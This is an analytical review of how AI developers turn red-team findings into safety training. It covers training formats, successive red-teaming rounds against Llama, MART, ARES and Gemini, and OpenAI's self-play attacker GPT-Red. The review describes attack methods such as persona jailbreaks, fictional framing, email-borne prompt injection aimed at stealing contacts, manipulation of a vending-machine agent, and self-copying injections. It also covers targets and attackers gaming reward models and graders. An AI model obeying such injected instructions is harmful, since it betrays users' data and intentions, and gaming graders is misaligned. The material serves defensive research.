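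Gu and colleagues report that adding the 512 pairs made the monitor miss fewer violations and raise fewer false alarms. They compared training with and without the pairs, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the harmless counterparts from the effect of having more examples of violations.

Training on harmless look-alikes of harmful requests reduces over-refusal but doesn't guarantee against it. Zheng and colleagues compared their system with A3, an earlier method that also trains on harmful requests paired with harmless ones. After A3 training, all four models they tested fully answered a smaller share of XSTest's harmless requests, with drops of 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points. Their own system raised this share by 2.0 and 2.8 points on two models and lowered it by 2.8 points on the other two. When a test shows that the model has become too cautious, their system can generate more look-alikes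 or give them more weight in training. This probably contributes to its better results, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

### Writing the answers and choosing a format

The developer now has to choose how to train on the prompts. A red-team finding supplies a different part of the training example in each format:

| Format | What the finding supplies | What the developer adds | How it can go wrong |
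|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The request | A good answer | The model learns a stock refusal or copies flaws in the answers |
| Preference training | The request and the failed answer, which becomes the worse of the pair | A better answer | The model learns an accidental difference between the answers, such as length |
| RL | The request | A grader and a rule for awarding points | The model learns the grader's biases, or gets no useful signal from the prompts |

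**SFT.** In the fake-review example, a good answer declines, explains briefly that readers would mistake the text for a real customer's opinion, and offers to draft a message inviting customers to leave reviews. Writing 180 such answers by hand is manageable. For larger datasets, developers usually generate the answers with a model, which can make them repetitive. WildTeaming used GPT-3.5 to write detailed refusals for the plain requests and reused them for the disguised versions. This is a sensible way to teach a model that a disguise shouldn't change the answer, but with about 83,000 disguised harmful prompts and only about 50,000 plain ones, many refusals must appear more than once, and none responds to the disguise.

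The quality of the answers matters because SFT trains the model to imitate them. WildTeaming removed every example with a refusal from the general-purpose dataset it started from, because some answers began by refusing and then complied anyway. When the researchers added existing public safety datasets in place of WildJailbreak, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. They suspect that the cause was data made for preference training, where the "better" answer only has to beat a worse one and may still be a bad one to imitate.

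An SFT example can contain a criticism of an answer instead of a refusal. In one method Zheng and colleagues tried, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, criticizes the target model's own answer and labels it safe or unsafe. The target model then learns to produce the criticism and the label. This uses the failed answer, which ordinary SFT throws away. Zheng and colleagues keep a criticism only if its label matches the existing one, which filters out some of the stronger model's mistakes.

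In preference training, the failed answer is paired with a better one and marked as the answer to avoid. The developer must make sure the two differ mainly in the behavior being corrected. If every better answer is a two-line refusal and every worse one is a full page of text, the model may learn to prefer short answers. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones need pairs too, with the helpful answer marked better and an unnecessary refusal marked worse, so that refusing isn't the preferred answer in every comparison.

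In RL, the developer has to decide what the grader will reward. One of the methods in ReSI gives the model a point for any safe answer to a harmful request. On a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the model earns the point only if its answer is safe and complies fully, so refusing everything no longer earns the highest reward. But a curt refusal of a harmful request earns as much as a helpful one, so a developer who prefers helpful refusals has to reward them separately.

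A biased grader can reinforce the wrong behavior. One of the evaluators in Wan and colleagues' comparison marked down refusals for mentioning bombs. A model trained with such a grader would have an incentive to refuse without saying what the problem was. Even small changes to the reward can matter. When Gu and colleagues raised their monitor's reward from 1 to 1.25 for correctly letting a safe action proceed, the share of safe tasks completed without an alarm rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, but the share of unsafe tasks on which the monitor failed to intervene in time also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%.

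RL also depends on the model sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing on the same prompt. In the common form that both research teams used, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the others. If all the answers get the same score, they give RL no direct signal. Gu and colleagues measured how often this happened after SFT but before RL by sampling eight decisions from their monitor at each of 4,111 points in the training data. All eight were correct at 54.8% of the points and all eight were wrong at 5.0%, so only about 40% of the points gave RL a direct signal.

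RL did little at the points where the monitor had always been wrong, which were the ones that most needed repair. After RL, only 15.1% of the monitor's decisions at those points were correct. Gu and colleagues then added a second training signal, in which a copy of the monitor sees the correct label and related notes, and training makes the wording this copy favors more likely. This raised the figure to just 16.9%. When a model fails every time, a developer would do better to start by training it on written answers and use RL once it gets some attempts right.

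At the other extreme, prompts that the model always handles correctly use computation without teaching it much. This is a common problem with old red-team findings, because the model has often changed since the red team tested it. Zheng and colleagues deal with this by attacking the current model at the start of every round, and some developers generate new attacks during RL.

The best format for a finding is hard to predict, so it makes sense to try several, as *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* did. Zheng and colleagues systematically combined each of three attack methods with each of three training methods, gave every combination the same 512 successful attacks per source, and trained briefly. The two combinations that most reduced successful attacks on a held-out set went on to full training. A short trial may favor methods that learn quickly, so the system can also retry one weaker combination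 with up to 2,048 attacks.

### Mixing the data and comparing runs

Training only on safety examples can damage a model's other abilities, so developers mix in ordinary data. The developer in the fake-testimonial example adds the 360 new prompts, with their answers, to a mix where they make up 3% of the 12,000 examples. This is close to WildJailbreak's share of the SFT data for Olmo 3, but research experiments often use far more. In the WildTeaming experiments, WildJailbreak made up 200,000 of the 500,000 examples, or 40%, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had earlier used at most 2,000 safety examples. Zheng and colleagues begin with safety data alone. If the model gets worse at following instructions, they can raise the share of ordinary examples to 15% or 20%, or train more gently. They can also include safety examples from earlier rounds so that the model keeps earlier fixes.

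The balance within the safety data also matters. Gu and colleagues used SFT to train a monitor on all 22,000 labeled steps in their recordings, 85% of which needed no intervention. The monitor failed to intervene in time on 67.1% of unsafe tasks. Cutting the number of no-intervention steps reduced the failure rate to 38.7%, but the share of safe tasks completed without an alarm also fell, from 86.3% to 79.2%.

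AutoRed provides a small, complete example of the whole conversion. Diao and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from their Medium set, had GPT-4o write refusals, added 7,000 general-purpose examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then compared the model with the original:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard (same source as the training prompts) | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM attacks | 44.55% | 19.35% |
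| BeaverTails requests | 1.57% | 0.14% |
| CodeChameleon attacks | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| MT-Bench, general ability (higher is better) | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The first four rows show attack success rates. After the training, only about three of AutoRed's own 820 prompts still succeeded. The success rate of ReNeLLM attacks, which the training data didn't include, fell by more than half, so the model had learned something beyond AutoRed's style. But nearly one in five ReNeLLM attacks still worked, and CodeChameleon attacks became slightly more successful, so a developer who looked only at the first row would greatly overestimate the improvement.

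None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This is a serious omission because AutoRed's prompts resemble technical questions from professionals, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse all of them. When Diao and colleagues asked eight large models whether the Hard prompts might lead to unsafe answers, GPT-4o flagged 70.24% of them and DeepSeek's model flagged 7.80%. A model that learns to refuse such prompts may also refuse real engineers and pharmacists. MT-Bench would probably not reveal this, since it tests general conversation and problem solving.

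Zheng and colleagues accept a new model only if it resists more attacks than the model it replaces. It must also stay within a set margin of the original model, the one from before the first round, on instruction following and on answering harmless requests. Comparing each new model with the original prevents small losses, each acceptable on its own, from adding up over many rounds.

### What did the invented chatbot learn?

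Suppose that after retraining, the chatbot that wrote fake testimonials has its failure rate fall from 30% to 2% in the three settings used for training, but only to 18% in the withheld setting, where the user asks for edits to a rough draft.

Training cut the rate at which the chatbot wrote fake testimonials about real businesses by 28 percentage points in the three settings it was trained on, to about 2%. In the fourth setting, which it wasn't trained on, the rate fell by 12 points, from about 30% to about 18%. If the chatbot had fully learned not to write these testimonials, the rate there would have fallen to about 2% too. So a little over 40% of the gain carried over, and the rest depended on the setting being familiar.

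On 60 prompts, a fall from 30% to 18% means roughly 11 failures instead of 18. If the developer ran each prompt only once, some of that difference could be luck, especially since the 60 prompts are variations on twelve requests. Running each prompt many times would reduce the effect of randomness in the chatbot's answers, but the developer would need new requests to broaden the test. The 2% figure may be too low if the developer measured it on the training prompts, because the chatbot could have memorized the answers. New rewordings in the same three settings would give a fairer figure.

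The developer also needs a second training run, with ordinary examples in place of the 360 new ones. If the failure rate in the withheld setting falls to 25% in that run, 5 of the 12 points of improvement did not come from the red team's findings. The developer should also write harmless requests that resemble those in the withheld setting and use them only for testing. If the chatbot now refuses a third of ordinary editing jobs, the failure rate may have dropped to 18% because the chatbot refuses more requests to edit reviews in general.

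The developer could next add the withheld setting to the training data. This would probably lower the failure rate in that setting too, but the developer would then need another withheld setting to test whether the chatbot had learned anything more general.

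## How much do repeated rounds reduce the failures they look for?

Microsoft credited repeated rounds for much of Phi-3's improvement, but published only one before-and-after comparison, the 75% fall on its red team's own prompts. A few other developers and researchers have published results from successive rounds or model versions, and the failure rate usually fell, often by more than half. How much safer this made the models depends on who attacked each version and whether the attacks were new to it.

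### People against Llama 2 and Llama 3

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model. Their expertise ranged from election fraud and cybersecurity to creative writing. Each person joined a subteam focused on one type of risk or one method of attack. They looked only for harmful answers in English, though some of their prompts were in other languages. Meta used their conversations as training data and continued red-teaming new versions for several months.

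Meta tracked how many successful attacks the average red teamer wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta also retested prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and new versions resisted an average of 90% of them.

The hourly rate is more informative because the red teamers could try new attacks. The 90% figure comes from attacks that Meta already knew about and may have trained on, and about one in ten of those still worked.

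But the hourly rate depends on the attackers and their tools as well as the model. Practice makes red teamers faster, while fatigue or a lack of new ideas makes them slower, and Meta doesn't say whether the same people attacked each version. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool a text classifier by hand, and 13 minutes to fool the same classifier with a tool that helped them rewrite the text. After the researchers retrained the classifier on such attacks, fooling it by hand took 44 minutes (95% confidence interval 31 to 67), roughly twice as long as before.

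Llama 2's red teamers also noticed changes that would not show up in a count of failures. Early versions tended to give harmful answers without comment. Slightly later versions often called the request inappropriate and then answered it anyway. Meta says the latest versions no longer did this.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring red-team exercises but doesn't give failure rates by round. Meta used the findings to improve its safety training data and internal benchmarks. Updating the benchmarks makes them more relevant, but scores from before and after an update aren't comparable.

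The report lists attacks that survived repeated repairs. Some attacks on the model's use of tools worked mainly on early checkpoints, the versions saved during development, but several conversational methods, including fictional scenarios, kept working across checkpoints, especially in combination. Llama 2's red teamers had already found that creative-writing requests got around refusals, and Meta had reported progress on this. A year later, a new generation of models had a similar weakness.

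Meta also found that safety training in English didn't readily transfer to other languages, although Microsoft reported good transfer with Phi-3.5. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety.

### Four rounds between two models

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) published the failure rate after every round. They used two copies of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, as attacker and target, and began with about 1,700 human-written prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, the target answered them, and a reward model (another name for the preference model used in RLHF) scored the answers. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker. Answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness became training data for the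 target.

The researchers also tested the target on two fixed sets of prompts. SafeEval came from the same human-written collection as the starting prompts, and the other set came from Anthropic. The table shows the share of answers that the reward model scored as unsafe:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval (752 fixed prompts) | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
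| Anthropic's set (2,312 fixed prompts) | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | not given | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the fixed sets, about 60% of the total improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round added little. In the second round, the failure rate on both sets fell by about a third, but the attacker's success rate rose slightly. A developer would have needed both measures to see that the target had improved on prompts people had written in advance while the attacker had kept up with it.

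As in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the reward model that judged the results had also shaped the target's training. By its scores, unsafe answers on SafeEval fell by 84.7%, but human raters found a fall of 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model flagged more answers than the humans did before the training and fewer afterwards, which suggests that the target had partly learned to give answers that this reward model scored as safe. Ge and colleagues ran the human evaluation because they were worried about this.

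The researchers stopped after round 4, when the target still failed on about 10% of the attacker's prompts, because so few successful attacks made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suggested that further progress would need human red teamers or other attack methods.

### One repair, then a second attack

RL reinforces a flawed reward model's mistakes, so the reward model may need repair too. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs both the reward model and the target, the model being tested. An attacking model assembles each request from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes both a harmful and a safe answer to it. The system checks whether the target answers harmfully and whether the reward model gives harmful answers high scores. It retrains the reward model on the cases that model got wrong, then uses the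 repaired reward model in RL to train the target on the requests it answered harmfully.

The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from Alibaba. In the first round, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a weakness. In the second, after one repair, 4.3% did. The automated judge seems to have been reliable. Three security researchers reviewed a sample of 100 answers from the first round and agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

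The second round used new requests, but they were presumably assembled from the same lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics. The 4.3% is therefore good evidence about one family of attacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their lists cover only single text messages, and that they didn't design the system to defend against some known jailbreaks.

The model also improved on public benchmarks. The share of answers that were not completely safe fell from 25% to 5% on HarmBench and from 21% to 3% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers ran the same repair with an existing safety dataset in place of their own attacks, the rates fell to 12% and 6%. Ordinary safety data could therefore have provided 13 of the 20 percentage points of improvement on HarmBench and 15 of the 18 on StrongREJECT, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the benefit of the red-team data. The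 red-team data still did better than the existing dataset, and with fewer examples, about 4,000 compared with 10,800.

Repairing the reward model also appears to have helped. When the researchers used their attacks to retrain only the target, 14% of its HarmBench answers were still unsafe, although the amount of attack data wasn't exactly the same. They think most of the remaining failures are ambiguous cases, and that fixing them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. They may be right, but they base this on examining the failures, not on a third round of repair.

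Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, tested their repaired models against a more persistent attacker. Their attacking model writes as an invented person, such as a student or a doctor, and revises each request for up to ten steps, guided by a score for the target's answer. Several personas are tried in parallel, and the attack succeeds if any of them gets the target to fulfil a harmful goal. The attack success rate is therefore the share of goals fulfilled rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

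The researchers fine-tuned three models on 300 successful prompts covering 50 goals. They then tested the models on fixed prompts from HarmBench and ran the full search again, using three different attacking models. The ranges in the table cover those three attackers:

| Target | HarmBench prompts refused, before and after | Goals achieved by search, before | Goals achieved by search, after |
|---|---|---|---|
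| Granite 3.3 8B | 36%, 99% | 100% | 34–76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26%, 99% | 49–91% | 8–31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27%, 86% | 100% | 97–100% |

Depending on the attacker, the attack success rate fell by 24 to 66 percentage points for Granite, 30 to 77 for Qwen, and only 0 to 3 for Llama. Yet Llama's refusal rate on the fixed prompts had tripled, so a developer who relied on that test would have thought the repair had worked.

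The search needed about three to four times as many queries to break Llama as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe making attacks harder as the realistic aim. But the search still averaged only about 80 to 150 queries per goal, which is not many for an automated attacker.

Morasso and colleagues don't explain why Llama benefited so little. They trained a small set of added weights for each model. Llama's set had half the rank of the others, and so less capacity, which may partly explain its small gain. The second search used the same method as the first and apparently the same 50 goals, so even the large gains for Granite and Qwen may not extend to other attacks.

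### Google's comparison across model versions

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, compares released versions rather than rounds of repair. Google had Gemini models attack each version, though they could see only its answers. Other Gemini models scored the results, and the attackers used the scores to improve their attempts. Google gave the attackers its content policies, trending topics and past incidents as starting points, and used the failures they found to build training data and tests.

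| Violations found | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rate of dangerous content fell by 44% between the two Pro models. In the Flash line, it fell between 1.5 and 2.0, then rose slightly. The newer models also had fewer helpfulness violations, so they don't seem to have become safer just by refusing more.

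These models differ in much more than their red-team data, and Google doesn't say whether all five faced the same attackers and topics. Google's automated tests of English prompts, which cover its content policies more broadly, show a much smaller change, with only 0.9% fewer violations for 2.5 Pro than for 1.5 Pro. Google attributes some of this to the newer models' greater willingness to answer borderline requests, and says nearly all the violations its staff reviewed were false alarms or not egregious.

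Google used three automated methods to develop prompt injection attacks, then measured how often the best attack from each method worked in 500 held-out scenarios. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96% to 68% for the first method and from 84% to 67% for the second. It rose from 82% to 98% for the third, which relies on tactics such as role-play. Google thinks this is because the more capable model was better at following the scenarios in these attacks. It then added training against prompt injection for Gemini 2.5, and the rates for 2.5 Flash were 41%, 4% and 54%, respectively.

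### Why a falling discovery rate is ambiguous

A red team may find fewer failures than in the previous round because the model is safer, because the attackers have run out of ideas, or because the attack set targets weaknesses of an earlier model and misses those of the current one.

In a side experiment, Ge and colleagues attacked their target model with strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised against other models. These attacks drew more harmful answers than any other method in round 1, but became much less effective after the first retraining. Training on them brought only a mediocre improvement on SafeEval, whose prompts are in ordinary language, so judging the repair by the drop in the attacks' success alone would have overestimated it.

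Attackers can also become repetitive while their success rate is still rising. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for 12 rounds, and repeated the experiment three times. To measure variety, Tava compared the meanings of different attacks written for the same harmful request. By the end, the attacks were only 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's, but their success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The loss of variety took time to appear, and in one run the attacks were slightly more varied after four rounds than at the start.

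*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points to a likely cause. In the first 12 rounds, new attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore has a reason to make new attacks similar to those that have already worked. *PIPETTE* (2026) suggests that prompt injection attackers may similarly raise their success rate by applying a few strategies to more tasks. A defender trained on such attacks can learn to block them while remaining vulnerable to others, and the discovery rate will still fall.

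### What a round has to include

A developer can check whether the attackers have become weaker by running the latest attacks on the original model. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed in round 1 and 6% in round 4. If the round-4 attacks still succeed about 30% of the time against the original model, the attackers are as effective as before and the new model resists them better. If they succeed only 8% of the time, most of the drop came from weaker attacks.

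Tava used this kind of control by scoring every version of the attacker against the original defender. Ge and colleagues didn't report one, so a weaker attacker could explain part of the fall from 31.9% to 10.2% in their last two rounds. A fairer test for human red teams gives people equal time with the old and new models without telling them which is which, since attacks designed for one model may not suit the other.

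Running old attacks on the new model shows whether earlier repairs still hold. *RvB* (2026) describes repeated attacks on a guardrail that screens prompts, and it tests each version of the guardrail against successful attacks from the current and earlier rounds. Meta's 90% for Llama 2 is a simpler figure of the same kind.

To detect a stale attack set, a developer needs attacks that had no influence on the training data, preferably from new people or a different method. Google withholds the prompts for its release tests from the development team and updates them as risks change. According to the Gemini 2.5 report, these updates make strict comparisons between model families difficult. A developer can keep results comparable by running each new set on the previous model too. The number of tries and the judge also have to stay the same, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give. The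 judge shouldn't be the model that supplied the training reward.

None of these tests reveals failures that every attacker misses, but software testers have ways to estimate how many there are. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes planting known flaws to see how many the testers find. A developer could similarly train a copy of a model to fail in specific ways and give it to the red team.

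Another method in that paper is to leave one team's findings unfixed and count how many a second team rediscovers. Suppose the first team finds 40 kinds of failure and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 30% of the first team's list. If it also found 30% of all kinds of failure, there are about 100 kinds, of which about 42 are still unknown. This assumes the teams work independently. If both start from the same public jailbreaks, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

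A single team can estimate its chance of finding a new kind of failure. *STADS* (2018) applies a method developed by Alan Turing to automated software testing. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of result is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If a red team has run 1,000 attacks and has seen 20 kinds of failure exactly once, the next attack has about a 2% chance of revealing a new kind. The estimate applies only if the team keeps choosing attacks in the same way, so it can't show what a different approach would find.

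Establishing that a failure rate is low also takes many attempts, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks with no successes, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the red team tried.

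## What changes when the red team is a trained model?

Training on a fixed collection of attacks risks teaching the model to recognize only those attacks. Self-play replaces the collection with an attacking model. The attacking and defending models train at the same time through reinforcement learning, and each improvement in one makes the other's task harder. Perez and colleagues suggested something like this in 2022, and Tava later tried it over 12 rounds.

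*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained it against a group of defenders, with about as much computation as it uses for the RL stage of a commercial model. OpenAI announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026 and used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

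### One round of self-play

Wallace and colleagues give the attacker roughly the powers of a real outsider. It may rewrite either one thing the defender will read, such as a search result, or a few unprotected files. It can't change the user's instructions or how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times.

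For example, suppose the defender is an assistant that reads a user's email. One round goes like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and one of the defenders. The task here is to list the week's meetings.
2. The system picks a place where the attacker may write and a goal. The attacker may rewrite the body of one email, and its goal is to make the assistant send the user's contacts to an outside address.
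3. The attacker drafts the email, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it. It then submits a final version, and the system discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the assistant sends the simulated contacts. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still lists the meetings.
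7. RL updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because an assistant that refused to open any email would otherwise get a perfect score. The practice runs in step 3 let the attacker work as a human red-teamer does. In a side experiment with an attacker that received no training, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack after another worked better than making the same number of separate attempts. The attacker often sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words, which a real attacker may not have.

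The rewards differ for other kinds of attack. When a user tries to override the developer's rules directly, a program can often check the result, for instance by looking for a secret number in the answer. One side usually succeeds when the other fails. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving only safe help.

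### Rejecting attacks that cheat

An attacker trained for success will exploit any loophole in the scoring. In the email example, it might break the message format or write something far too long for an email. The checks in step 4 can reject both. Two more filters apply to jailbreaks. One rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

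After a qualitative review, Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective, but their examples include a remaining loophole. One defender had instructions not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit this kind of ambiguity. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to satisfy the program, perhaps by avoiding Chinese, without becoming harder to hijack.

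### Why one defender isn't enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had in 2022. If one attack works on the only defender, training does little to push the attacker toward others.

OpenAI therefore used several defenders, some of them highly resistant to different kinds of attack. A trick that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better if it first probes for weaknesses. To test whether an attacker learns to do this, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine defenders that were not being trained. They then tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to the original defender.

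This is good evidence of variety across targets, but it doesn't show how varied the attacks on a single target were. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity within single targets too, based on reading the attacks. Tava instead measured the similarity of attacks on the same request and found that it grew over time.

Letting the defenders learn also helped. Attackers trained against fixed defenders learned to beat them, but did worse against others and were more likely to repeat themselves. In self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also beat almost every version of the defender more often than earlier ones did. This comparison, which Ge and colleagues' experiment lacked, shows that the attacker was really improving.

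The best evidence that a trained attacker produces better training data comes from a small controlled experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct prompt injections, using three attackers. The first was an ordinary model instructed to attack, the second was the same kind of model with practice runs, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests withheld from training.

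### How good an attacker is GPT-Red?

OpenAI tested its model GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Some of this advantage came from the practice runs. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and considerably better when it could practice. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would never consider. The competition had already supplied the scenarios and goals, and devising those is often the part of red teaming that takes the most imagination.

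Training made the most difference on hard problems. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and each attempted the whole set three times independently. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

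GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it announced the result.

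### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

After it finished training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and included them among the many capability and safety tasks in GPT-5.6's RL training. It did not release any of the defenders from self-play as its next product. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that the model's skill at attacking doesn't end up in a public model.

Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to training previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Either way, some of the models that OpenAI compares with GPT-5.6 had received a weaker form of the same training.

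For one test, OpenAI ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from the training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best.

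These numbers are less impressive than the others OpenAI reports, but they're among the most informative, because the attacks were harder than those in training or came from unfamiliar tasks. In the weakest area, nearly half of the attacks may still have succeeded. The true share could be somewhat lower, since Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

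OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onward in the competition's scenarios, and let it practice against each one. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested the models without the additional protections it uses in its products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition when OpenAI replayed them. The grader marked one attack as successful, but a human reviewer found that the grader was wrong.

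The largest gains were on direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections.

### What the results leave open

GPT-Red supplied the attacks for GPT-5.6's training and was then the attacker in many of the tests. The figure below 4% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. Microsoft's 75% reduction for Phi-3 had a similar weakness, but OpenAI's test is more demanding because GPT-Red could generate new attacks and adapt them to GPT-5.6.

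The comparison between models also favors the newest one. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. It may have done worse against GPT-5.6 partly because it hadn't learned that model's weaknesses. A fairer test would be to train GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and then measure its success again. OpenAI could run this test, since it plans to keep training stronger attackers against stronger defenders.

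OpenAI averaged the rate of below 4% over attempts, so GPT-Red might succeed in more than 4% of the scenarios if it kept trying. If every attempt had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 87% of the time. The chance probably varies a lot between scenarios, with some close to impossible and others fairly easy, so the real figure could be much lower than 87%. The rate still isn't comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios.

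The replayed human attacks are valuable because they come from a different source, but they are fixed, whereas a person who saw GPT-5.6 ignore an attack would try something else. GPT-5.1 may also have already resisted most of these attacks, since people had succeeded against it in only 13% of the scenarios.

It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red's data. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, and a more capable model may be better at noticing a suspicious instruction. The controlled experiment with the smaller defender makes it likely that the self-play attacks helped. Training a second GPT-5.6 without them would show how much they helped, but it would be expensive.

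Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI also reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, adds a mitigation and tests again.

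GPT-Red has kept finding problems since GPT-5.6 was trained. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). An agent that read one copied it into its own emails and files, where another agent could read it. This happened only in simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models against such self-copying, and outside commentators recommend that companies also limit which agents can write files or send messages. Those limits seem wise even if the training works, because an agent that isn't allowed to send email can't spread an injection that way.

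### Should one model play both sides?

Academic researchers have tried self-play on much smaller models, and they disagree about how to set up the game. In Self-RedTeam, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2025, one model plays both attacker and defender, and each side gains what the other loses. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against both choices in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and propose an alternative, AdvGame, which was developed at Meta and first appeared in December 2025.

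They object to a single model because one trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks, while one that writes good attacks when asked is unsafe to release. Paulus and colleagues ran into the first problem. The standard Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and kept the standard version as the defender.

They object that the scoring makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker gets the defender to produce gibberish, the attacker wins, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker could then concentrate on confusing the defender, which wouldn't teach the defender much about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

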